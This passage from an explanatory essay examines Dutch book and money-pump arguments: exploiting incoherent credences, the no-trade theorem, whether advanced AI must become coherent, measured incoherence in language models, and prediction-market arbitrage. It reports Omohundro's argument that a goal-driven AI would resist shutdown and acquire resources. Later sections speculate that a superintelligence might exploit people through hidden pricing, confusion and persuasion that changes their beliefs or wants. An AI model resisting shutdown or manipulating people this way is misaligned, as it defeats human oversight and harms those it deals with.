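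In one way, though, the neighbour is easier to exploit than Anna, because he wins 45 percent of his bets. After 100 bets of equal size, he has about a 13 percent chance of being ahead, and even if he is behind, he may blame bad luck. His credences are also consistent, so he would find no inconsistency by checking them.

### Why philosophers don't let the bookmaker know more

Such losses don't show whether the neighbour is rational, so philosophers exclude them from Dutch book and money-pump arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes losses that we can work out from the person's own credences and values from losses that require the bookmaker to have superior knowledge of the facts. Gustafsson doesn't allow an exploiter to rely on knowledge that the victim lacks, but he mentions Briggs's alternative suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the victim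 expects. On that view, the dean could know any number of secrets about the university, as long as he made exactly the offers Nora expected.

The rule needs particular care in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer (2015) discusses in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember waking on Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2 or 1/3.

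In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock described a Dutch book against a Beauty who answers 1/2. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells her a bet on tails that costs $15 and returns $30. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker sells her a bet on heads that costs $10 and returns $20.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet on tails | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet on heads | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet on heads | No bet | −$10 |
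| Net result | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker doesn't need inside knowledge to make twice as many sales after tails. A bookmaker who slept, woke and forgot on the same schedule as Beauty could follow the same instructions without ever knowing the day or the result of the toss. A bookmaker who knew the result could offer her bets on heads only when the coin had landed tails. That would take money from a Beauty with either credence, so it wouldn't help us decide which credence is right.

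(Even Hitchcock's book doesn't work on everyone. As Draper and Pust pointed out, Beauty may reason that if she buys the bet on heads now, she will also buy it at any other awakening. She then stands to lose $20 after tails but to gain only $10 after heads, so she refuses.)

This rule makes sense for a test of rationality, but a real exploiter would have no reason to follow it. Anna lost more to a machine that had information about the weather than to one that used only her inconsistent prices.

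### Calibration and accuracy

Shapira's AI, which places well-calibrated bets against humanity, would be using an information advantage. Good calibration means that events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. To profit, the AI would need forecasts more accurate than the prices it could trade at, because calibration alone isn't enough. For example, someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no edge over anyone.

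Most people who might bet against a superintelligence are not professional forecasters, so it wouldn't have to beat professionals. It could probably gain an advantage of at least five percentage points over someone who rarely thinks about the question. The people most exposed are probably those who bet often on public events and think they are good at it.

### Treating the offer as evidence

Anna's neighbour can protect himself by asking why anyone would offer him the bet. Suppose his credence that a local factory will close this year is 0.5, and a stranger offers to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it closes. A stranger who knows what will happen will try to sell him the bet if the factory is going to stay open and buy it if the factory is going to close. A stranger who doesn't know is equally likely to do either. The neighbour can use this to work out what the bet is worth after he hears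 the offer.

| Chance that the stranger knows | Value of the bet if the stranger wants to sell | Value of the bet if the stranger wants to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| 90% | $0.05 | $0.95 |

He should pay no more than the amount in the second column and sell for no less than the amount in the third. The gap between these prices, in dollars, equals the chance that the stranger knows, so he would hardly ever trade with someone he thought was nearly certain to know.

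Even these prices may be too generous. A stranger with no inside knowledge would also think the bet was worth $0.50, so wouldn't sell it for $0.40. Anyone willing to sell at $0.40 probably knows the factory will stay open, and the neighbour should refuse that price too. He can repeat this reasoning at every lower price until he is unwilling to buy at all.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind in 1982, the *no-trade theorem*. It applies to traders who start with the same probabilities, or at least agree about what any new evidence would mean. These traders don't enjoy risk, and they have already made every trade that would benefit them all, such as insuring each other against accidents. Some of them then receive private information. If everyone is willing to make a further trade, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so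 on, then none of them can expect to gain from the trade. If they dislike risk, they won't make it at all. Each trader learns from the others' willingness, and this cancels out any advantage they thought they had.

People do bet against each other, so at least one of these assumptions often fails. Some people enjoy gambling. Others start from different opinions or think, sometimes wrongly, that they are better informed than the person on the other side. Trading with someone who knows more can also be sensible. An insurer has much better figures on house fires than a homeowner does, but the homeowner may still be wise to buy insurance, because losing the house would be a disaster and the premium is affordable. The neighbour has no such reason to bet on the factory, so he loses nothing by refusing.

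The same caution helps in mathematics. Suppose a woman thinks each digit of π she doesn't know is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. A man names a digit for a distant position, and she sells him a bet for $0.10 that pays $1 if he is right. He is right, and she loses $0.90. If she initially thought there was a one in a thousand chance that he had computed the digits, she should think it about 50 percent likely after he has been right three times in a row, and about 99 percent likely after five. By then she would have lost $4.50, and she could tell that she should stop without computing any digits herself.

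Refusing to bet with a much better-informed party also stops Dutch books, so a person who follows this rule doesn't have to find out whether an offer exploits their ignorance or their incoherence.

The rule is harder to apply when people don't know who is making the offer. A superintelligence could trade on an exchange, or through thousands of small accounts that looked like ordinary customers. The neighbour would then have to widen his price gap for everyone. This would protect him from the machine, but he would also turn down many good offers from honest people.

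## Whether the AI itself must be coherent

AI researchers have more often applied these theorems to the AI itself than to the people it might exploit. They argue that an AI with inconsistent beliefs or preferences would keep losing things it values, so whatever makes AI systems more capable should also make them more consistent. If that is right, we can predict something about a superintelligence's beliefs and preferences before anyone builds one.

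The usual prediction is that a superintelligence will *maximise expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in those outcomes. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility has coherent credences and no cyclic preferences.

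### From exploitation to coherence

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utilities and would try to act like the rational agents of economics. He explained why in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take money from it, and competing species have a similar incentive in evolution. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards consistency, but they act only on weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. An AI that can examine and rewrite its own code could look for every possible weakness, including those no rival has found, and remove them if this didn't take too many resources.

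Omohundro thought that a consistent AI could be dangerous even with a harmless goal. A robot that cares only about winning chess games can't win any while it is switched off, so it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It would also try to get more resources.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015). He imagines an agent with circular preferences among three cities, which spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it started. This is clearly a waste even without a theorem, so the agent might notice it and change, or its programmers might change the agent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argues, roughly, that an AI needn't care about a formula just because academics like it. If it stops wasting resources in ways it can see, its behaviour will come to fit the formula anyway.

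Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large, specific inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because the agent could also find and fix anything that people can work out with so little effort. He allows for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do the agent no harm. He also doesn't predict perfect coherence. An agent asked how likely a mathematical statement A is, and then how likely it is that A and B are both true, might give a higher answer to the second question because B reminds it of a way to prove A. This resembles the mistake about Linda, and an agent with limited computing power can't avoid every case of it.

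### Why avoiding exploitation may not be enough

Bales divides the argument into three claims and rejects them all. The first is that anyone who violates any of the four axioms behind expected utility is vulnerable to a money pump. The axioms are transitivity, independence, *completeness* (for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent) and *continuity* (you will risk a bad outcome for a better one if the risk is small enough). Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An AI that violated it might pay a penny to avoid a one in a thousand chance of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one in a trillion chance. That may be odd, but each penny buys a lower chance of disaster, so the AI has no sure loss.

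The second claim is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though no member's are. Boards keep voting this way despite fierce commercial competition, presumably because nobody can easily exploit the cycles or because voting has other advantages. A more intelligent agent might even be less consistent, since it would notice finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent.

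An exploiter must also know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. Someone who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit an AI's circular preferences about it. Consistency also has disadvantages. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C to A. Bales expects only that exploitation will push AI systems towards consistency, especially where people could otherwise take advantage of them.

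He objects to the third claim, that the prediction would be useful, because any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Even the man who pays to swap fruit in a circle might want a different fruit at each moment. To predict what an AI will do, we also need some idea of what it is likely to want.

### A gap in the theorems

Elliott Thornley, who warned people without probabilities about Dutch books, thinks many writers on AI have overstated what the theorems prove. He says no theorem shows, as these writers claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another available one. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent fits the expected utility formula if and only if it obeys the four axioms, but it doesn't concern losses. The Dutch book theorem does,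 but it restricts an agent's credences, not its preferences.

He thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose an AI has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and that adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. The AI can't be indifferent between the egg and the album, because then it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader could offer it the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg for the album. If it accepted both offers, it would have the egg again but would have lost the dollar.

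But its preferences don't force it to accept both. Thornley suggests a rule that the AI never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the AI has given up the egg with the dollar, the rule forbids taking the egg alone, so it keeps the album. If its preferences contain no cycles and it knows what offers are coming, it can follow the rule without choosing something it likes less.

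The replies to Thornley were rather heated. One critic proved a simple theorem that agents with cyclic preferences are open to money pumps, and said that any plain English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that an agent can have acyclic preferences without maximising expected utility. Another critic argued that an agent with no preference between two goods wouldn't object to swapping them, so a trader could use such swaps to complete a cycle. Someone answered that the agent would object if it preferred not to lose money, which seems right if it can remember its earlier trades.

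A better reply is that an agent following Thornley's rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice restricts later ones. Bales also suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if we only want to predict behaviour. So Thornley seems right about the theorems, but an AI that has been making choices for a long time might be hard to distinguish from one with complete preferences.

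### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, asks why an incoherent agent would regard its losses as a reason to become coherent. Suppose an AI prefers more money to less, but treats an apple as worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. Each swap is fair by its own values, so those values also imply that $1 is as good as $2. If we call the result a loss, we are trusting its preference for more money over its valuations of apples. The AI could use the same inconsistent values to justify becoming less coherent.

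Yudkowsky's taxi example avoids this problem by assuming that the agent has a consistent preference for money as well as inconsistent preferences about cities. That assumption seems fair for a machine built to save or earn money. Its programmers could also correct it even if it saw no reason to change. Grace has the impression that people become more coherent over time, though she would like an explanation that also covers unfamiliar kinds of mind. AI Impacts' *Agency*, a summary page from a group that studies the future of AI, concludes that an agent with preferences probably faces some pressure to become more coherent.

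The threat of exploitation gives an AI a reason to become coherent only if someone is able to exploit it. In an online discussion of Thornley's argument, one reader asked who could money-pump a superintelligence. It might lose money in financial markets through mistakes about share prices, and people might bargain with it while it still needed their help, but neither would give it much reason to make its other preferences coherent. Another reader replied that people might be unable to rely on its incoherence to shut it down even if it weren't perfectly coherent.

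### Whether the same defences protect people

If an AI can keep its inconsistent preferences because nobody makes it offers that exploit them, or because it refuses such offers, then Anna can keep her inconsistent credences for the same reasons. Anyone who thinks incoherence is safe for an AI but ruinous for a person has to explain the difference. If exploitation were strong enough to make every advanced AI coherent, we would also expect it to have made people and companies more coherent than they are, since they have been trading with clever rivals for centuries.

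The most important difference between a superintelligence and people is probably the opponent each would face. People who traded with a superintelligence would know little about its preferences and might be unable to find a Dutch book against it. The superintelligence, however, might learn their prices from years of messages and purchases, and it might have the money and access to trade on what it learned. Bales's requirement that an exploiter have the knowledge, desire and ability to exploit someone is therefore much less reassuring for people, who might be protected only by the machine's aims.

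Refusing is a different kind of defence because Anna doesn't have to be cleverer than the bookmaker to do it. Thornley's rule is also simple enough for people to use. Suppose Nora, whose preferences among the dean's three contracts go in a circle, has swapped contract A for contract C. When the dean offers her B, she remembers that she has already given up A, which she prefers to B, and she refuses. She turns down a contract she likes better than C, but she escapes the pump. A superintelligence could make the rule harder to follow by disguising an option she had already rejected, so the rule works best for people who keep records.

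An AI may be better than Anna at repairing itself, because it could search its own code for inconsistencies, while she can correct only those she notices or is told about. But Bales suggests that exploitation between AIs might differ from exploitation between people, because a rival could get hold of an AI's source code. The rival could then test thousands of offers on a copy before making one to the original. So an AI that people couldn't exploit could still be exploited by another AI.

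### Dutch books against language models

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't become fully coherent. The argument starts from the fact that these models produce text by predicting which word is likely to come next. When someone asks a model for the probability of an event, it therefore predicts which number is likely to follow the question, which isn't the same as judging how likely the event is.

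In his example, A and B can't both be true, and the model divides its confidence among three views of how likely they are.

| Model's confidence in the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives the most likely answer, it assigns 30 percent to A and 40 percent to B, following the first view. But it assigns 30 percent to "A or B", because the other two views both assign that probability and have a combined confidence of 0.6. If it traded $100 bets at these prices, it would buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. It would lose $40 whatever happened.

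A person who was equally unsure could average the three views, giving 21 percent for A, 25 percent for B and 46 percent for "A or B", which is coherent. Many chatbots choose their answers partly at random, which makes them easier to exploit. A bookmaker could ask the same question repeatedly, then buy a bet when the answer is low and sell it when the answer is high. Goldstein constructs a money pump in the same way, and suggests that people might one day use such pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI.

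The "never" in Goldstein's title depends on his assumptions. He assumes that the model is unsure which number to give, not just whether the event will happen. If it worked out the average first, it could be nearly certain that the right answer for A was 21 percent, but Goldstein thinks that training discourages such certainty. He also assumes that each question comes in a separate conversation. In a single conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit, and he accepts that it could then be coherent.

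The difference between separate and single conversations was large in tests that Oxford researchers reported in October 2026 in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three language models about future events, using questions from a forecasting benchmark, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film would score at least 95 percent on a review site. There were ten scenarios for each of three rules:

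- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- An event shouldn't be more probable than a broader event that includes it.
- The probabilities of a full set of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen, should add up to 1.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one chat, they could do so in only 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The samples were small, and the three models tested did not include the strongest models of late 2026. But the drop suggests that the models could follow the rules when all the answers that had to agree were in the same chat.

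People have an advantage here. Anna can usually remember on Tuesday what she paid on Monday, but a model that answers each question in a new chat, with no shared record, cannot check its earlier trades. A company that let such a model buy and sell for it would need to record the trades itself.

### How large the inconsistencies are

Dragonevskiy measured the possible profit in four small models. He decided beforehand to treat the problem as too small to matter if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 per unit staked for every model. The medians ranged from 0 to 0.024, so by his test the problem was too small to matter.

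He then analyzed the same answers in ways he hadn't planned, so this evidence is weaker. When he compared a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.50. At that level, the model is nearly certain that a claim is true when asked in one form and nearly certain that it is false when asked in another.

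Dragonevskiy traces part of the problem to how developers train these models. Suppose one author believes a claim, another denies it, and both write in two styles. If the believer wrote 60 percent of the texts in the first style and 40 percent in the second, the model that best predicts those texts will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second. A bookmaker can then sell the model a $1 bet on the claim for $0.60 in the first style, buy it back for $0.40 in the second, and keep $0.20. More data won't help, because the model's predictions about the texts are already right. But whoever asks the question chooses the style, and that choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

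He also trained the smallest model against a program that searched for profitable books, while rewarding the model for accurate answers. The average profit from rewording fell to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for a model trained only on facts, and accuracy was slightly higher. An earlier version had no separate reward for accurate probabilities on the claims in the bets, and half of its runs went wrong. In some cases, the model gave every claim a credence of about 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative.

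Low incoherence can also come from overconfidence. The largest model assigned most claims credences close to 0 or 1. If a model assigns 1 to a claim and 0 to its denial, the two credences add up to 1 even if the claim is false. Nobody can make a Dutch book from that pair, but anyone who knows the claim is false can win money by betting against it.

### A bookmaker needs only one book

These studies don't show that an incoherent AI would be unable to exploit people. Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.7 that there will be a rail strike and also 0.7 that there won't. It can still sell Anna her two bets on the weather and keep $0.80. Its incoherent credences about the strike would matter only if someone offered it bets on the strike, and even then Anna wouldn't get her money back.

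The machine does have to work out its own payouts correctly. Suppose it sells her two bets for $0.90 each, one paying $1 if it rains that day and the other paying $1 if the morning is dry, because it wrongly assumes that only one can win. If the morning is dry and it rains in the afternoon, the machine owes her $2 and loses $0.20. It needs to know which combinations of results are possible and what it would owe in each, but it doesn't need a coherent opinion about how likely they are.

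The AI could leave that work to an ordinary program. In another part of *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out probabilities for invented proteins from experimental results. On the harder problems, which have no exact formula, it identified simulation as the right method but sometimes made up the results. When it could write and run code, its answers came close to the correct probabilities. Checking a small Dutch book is much easier, because the program only has to add up the payments in each possible outcome.

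Premise 3 of the exploitation argument, that a superintelligence could find and offer a losing set of bets, therefore doesn't depend on whether Omohundro and Yudkowsky are right about coherence. Bales's and Thornley's objections are reasons to doubt that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility, but an AI that didn't could still sell Anna her two bets.

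## What happens when inconsistent people trade

Economists have run money pumps in laboratories on people who showed *preference reversal*, which means choosing one bet over another but putting a higher price on the bet they turned down. These people knew the odds, so the inconsistency was in their preferences, not their credences. The results are still useful evidence about the acceptance premise because they show how people react when a series of trades has cost them money.

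### Pumping people on purpose

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the early experiments, several of which used this pair of bets:

- The safe bet wins $4 with a chance of 35 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with a chance of 11 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.50.

Suppose a safe bet and a long shot are each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who first reported this in 1971, thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and don't subtract enough for the chance of missing it. In their experiment with real payoffs, 32 percent of decisions showed this reversal and only 5 percent the opposite. Gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino gave similar results. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding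 in 1979, but when people in their real-money group chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in a group paid a fixed fee.

After one experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but had valued the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She talked him through a money pump.

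| Trade | Student's running total |
|---|---|
| Pays 550 points for the long shot | −550 |
| Swaps the long shot for the safe bet | −550 |
| Sells the safe bet for 401 points | −149 |

He said he noticed the loss immediately, and asked how many times they were going to do this. But he was reluctant to change his answers. To stop losing by changing only his price for the long shot, he would have had to lower it to 399 or less, and he thought it was worth more than that. He could see that he was losing, but he didn't know which of his judgments was wrong.

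Other researchers made people take the losses. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, studied reversals together with arbitrage, which is trading on inconsistent prices for a riskless profit. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people who reversed their preferences through losing cycles of trades. These people soon gave answers that nobody could exploit and avoided the same mistake with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices, where mistakes cost nothing, including some that involved lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly became consistent by lowering their prices for long shots. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, hypothetical examples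 of money pumps had similar effects, so people could learn without losing money.

Chu and Chu's rules made people accept the trades, as the acceptance premise assumes they would. People still escaped the pump by changing their answers. This is good evidence against the claim that they would go on losing indefinitely, although the experiments made the losses unusually easy to see. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out that an unambiguous loss within minutes of a decision has a sobering effect. An exploiter could delay the losses or hide them among other trades.

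People are also harder to exploit because they usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If the student would sell the long shot for 550 points but pay only 380 for it, he would gain 21 points from the cycle instead of losing 149. With imaginary payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the usual reversal in 42.5 percent of decisions when they asked for selling prices, but in 27.1 percent when they asked for buying prices.

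Loomes and colleagues tested whether market experience would remove these inconsistencies without anyone running a money pump. Over repeated markets, the difference between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not. This is slightly worrying, because experience seems to reduce the price gap that protects people without removing the underlying inconsistency. Markets correct only mistakes that lose people money. Someone who would pay too much for a long shot at an auction but is outbid loses nothing and has no reason to reconsider.

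Some reversals may also be random. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that when people had an incentive to state their true prices, stable preferences plus random error explained their behaviour. If so, a person who reversed once might not do it again, and an exploiter would have to check the person's prices before each cycle.

### Riskless profits on a prediction market

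Traders make money from inconsistent probabilities outside the laboratory. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens. Suppose an election has three candidates, and shares in them cost $0.40, $0.30 and $0.20. Exactly one candidate will win, so a trader can buy one share in each for $0.90 and collect $1.

| | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins | Third candidate wins |
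|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, who sold the first share | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Quentin, who sold the second share | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Rosa, who sold the third share | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Trader, who bought all three | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Priya, Quentin and Rosa together lose $0.10 for certain, like Ann and Ben, who disagreed in the earlier example. But two of them will make money. All three may have coherent credences, since each only has to think that one candidate's share is overpriced. The inconsistency is in the market's prices, which no single person chose.

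*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from such inconsistencies in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from trading several outcomes of the same market, as in the example, and about $10.6 million from trading both sides of a single yes-or-no question. The most successful account made $2 million over 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 per transaction. Several of the top accounts traded so often that they looked like bots.

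Saguillo and colleagues identified the winning accounts but did not trace the losses to particular people. The money came from the traders on the other side, and some of them will have profited from their own bets, as two of the three sellers do in the example. So the $40 million doesn't measure how much anyone lost by having incoherent beliefs.

The total is also uncertain. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter criteria to the same period and found only $291,424 in profit. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped trades that an account made within about an hour, and did not require the account to cover unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys a share in one candidate and waits half an hour before buying the rest takes a risk, because the other prices could rise in the meantime. Gebele and colleagues counted a profit only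 if the trader completed the whole set within ten minutes, or bought the shares within about ten seconds of using a Polymarket tool that exchanges certain sets of shares for cash or other shares.

They also left out trades on both sides of a single question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy one side as an offer to sell the other. In a week of data from May 2026, the two lists of offers matched exactly except for 20 isolated glitches. Much of the $10.6 million may therefore have come from people who bought one side, waited, and bought the other after the price moved in their favour. Gebele and colleagues estimated total profits of $1.12 million over all the periods they studied, excluding a suspicious cluster of trades that made about $382,000 in seven minutes.

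In hour-long samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues timed 624 episodes in which prices were inconsistent enough that exploiting them would cover trading fees. Of these, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others were much shorter. Their median length was 16 seconds when shares in the outcomes were too cheap and 8 seconds when shares against the outcomes were too cheap, though there were only five episodes of the second kind.

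A gap can last because closing it isn't worth the wait. Traders can use Polymarket's tool to turn a full set of shares against the candidates into cash immediately, but if they buy a full set of shares in the candidates, they have to wait for the result. If that set costs $0.99 and the election is six months away, the trader makes one cent, while the same money in a savings account paying 5 percent a year would earn about two and a half cents. Where traders could use the tool, competition seems to have reduced their profits. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in early 2024 to about $0.20 later that year and in 2025, and to about $0.08 by early 2026.

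A superintelligence could presumably beat existing bots to many of these trades. It might also find inconsistencies they overlook, such as one between a market on who wins an election and a market on the winning margin. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for such connections among markets on the 2024 US election, and confirmed 13 connected pairs by hand. Traders had made only about $95,000 from them, although a better model might have found more pairs. In any case, premise 5 of the exploitation argument excludes profits from sellers like Priya, Quentin and Rosa, because making each of them coherent wouldn't necessarily change the prices they accept.

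### How competition between sellers can protect people

A seller may know about a customer's mistake and still be unable to profit from it. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. This mistake costs them nothing in a normal market, where apples have the same price for everyone. But if they believe only apples from one farm will work, the farmer can charge them a fortune.

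Laibson uses the same idea to show how competition can stop a Dutch book against someone whose preferences change over time. Oscar has three portions of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. He always gives each later day half the weight of the present one. Today he therefore cares equally about the two days to come, but tomorrow he will care twice as much about that day as about the next. He doesn't foresee this change. (The example also assumes that each extra portion on the same day is worth less to him than the one before.)

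Suppose only one trader makes him offers. Today, the trader offers to even out his food across the final two days in return for a little of the total. Tomorrow, the trader offers to move some of the food back, again for a little of the total.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar's food at the start | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
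| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

Oscar finds both trades acceptable when he makes them, but he ends up with less food on every day. If traders compete for his business, one of them will offer to even out the last two days without taking anything, leaving him with 3, 1.5 and 1.5 portions. When he changes his mind tomorrow, he can trade back to his original 3, 2 and 1 without losing any food.

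*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds even if people have false beliefs about their own future behaviour. It also holds for almost any preferences, as long as what people consume on one day doesn't affect how much they value consumption on another. The theorem requires trading to be free. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that if trades have a cost, Dutch books become plausible, but only against people who mispredict their own behaviour.

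Although the theorem is about people like Oscar, competition can protect Anna, whose credences about the weather are incoherent, in much the same way. She would pay $0.90 for each of her bets. If several sellers offer a bet on rain for $0.52 and a bet on no rain for $0.52, she can buy both for $1.04 and lose $0.04 instead of $0.80. This works as long as the sellers want her business and she compares prices, even if no seller knows that she is incoherent or wants to help her.

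Avoiding a Dutch book is a low standard, though. In another of Laibson's examples, someone like Oscar starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 portions of food for three days and ends up with 3, 2 and 1 after trading in a competitive market. This isn't a Dutch book, because he has more food on the first day and the same total. But by his preferences on each of the three days, he would have been better off not trading.

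### What competition does not prevent

Competing sellers can also make money from customers who don't understand what they are buying. Laibson gives the example of a printer that cost $29.99 with its first ink cartridges but would use about $2,400 worth of ink over four years. In one survey he cites, only 3 percent of buyers said they knew the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer. A rival could advertise its honest prices, but it may then be paying to educate customers who stay with the first company and avoid the hidden charges. For example, someone who knows about a bank's penalty fees can take its cheap account and avoid them.

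Competition can still return some of the hidden profit to customers by lowering the advertised price. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, explains why it may not return all of it. If banks used their penalty fees to fund large bonuses for new customers, people with no interest in banking would take the bonus and avoid the fees. This limits how far banks can lower the initial price, so they keep some of the profit from customers who pay the fees. Heidhues and colleagues also show that borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control can take on too much debt even when competition leaves lenders with no profit.

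Buyers sometimes respond differently to the same total price depending on how a seller divides it. In 80 eBay auctions that Hossain and Morgan ran in 2003, average revenue including shipping was $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14 when it cost $3.99. The buyers may have had coherent credences, but they gave too little attention to part of the price. A superintelligence that wrote contracts or designed shops could probably find many more ways to exploit such inattention.

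### If one seller is far abler than the rest

Competition limits what a superintelligence can charge for things that other sellers also offer. If it joined the sellers who charge Anna $0.52 for each bet, knowing her credences wouldn't let it charge her $0.90. It could make $0.04 from the pair, and perhaps drive out the other sellers by charging a little less. To make the full $0.80, it would have to be the only seller or stop her from looking elsewhere.

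A superintelligence could exploit an inconsistent person more easily with unusual goods. Many people can sell bets on tomorrow's weather, but perhaps nobody else would offer a bet on a particular combination of six medical claims or on an obscure mathematical statement. If no one else could find the inconsistency and price the necessary bets, no rival would offer the person a better deal. Competition between several equally able AIs could protect the person, unless the AIs cooperated with each other. The person could also refuse to buy anything they can't price elsewhere, which would rule out most of these bets.

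People may find it harder to compare prices if they rely on the machine that is selling to them. Even without a monopoly, confusion about quality can keep prices high. In one model that Laibson presents, customers judge each product's value with random errors that follow a bell curve. Increasing the number of sellers from ten to a million reduces the markup by only about two thirds, because each customer still tends to buy from a seller they have overestimated. A superintelligence that could add to people's confusion could therefore profit even in a market with many sellers, whether or not its customers are coherent.

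### Keeping people trading through persuasion

A superintelligence might try to talk people out of their reluctance. Persuading someone to make a single payment may not be enough, because the acceptance premise requires people to keep trading after seeing themselves lose.

In her interview, Lichtenstein got the student to agree to the trades one at a time, partly by asking whether they sounded reasonable. Even so, before the cycle was complete, he remarked that he was losing money. But this was one student in a game played for points, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive, so other people might not resist as well as he did.

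Persuasion can also work on coherent people. Suppose Anna's neighbour thinks a local factory has a 50 percent chance of closing, and a machine persuades him that the chance is 80 percent. His credence that it will stay open falls to 20 percent, so he remains coherent. The machine can now charge him $0.75 for a bet that pays $1 if the factory closes. If the true chance is still 50 percent, he loses $0.25 on average. A machine could also change what he wants, for example by convincing him to give money to a cause he had never cared about.

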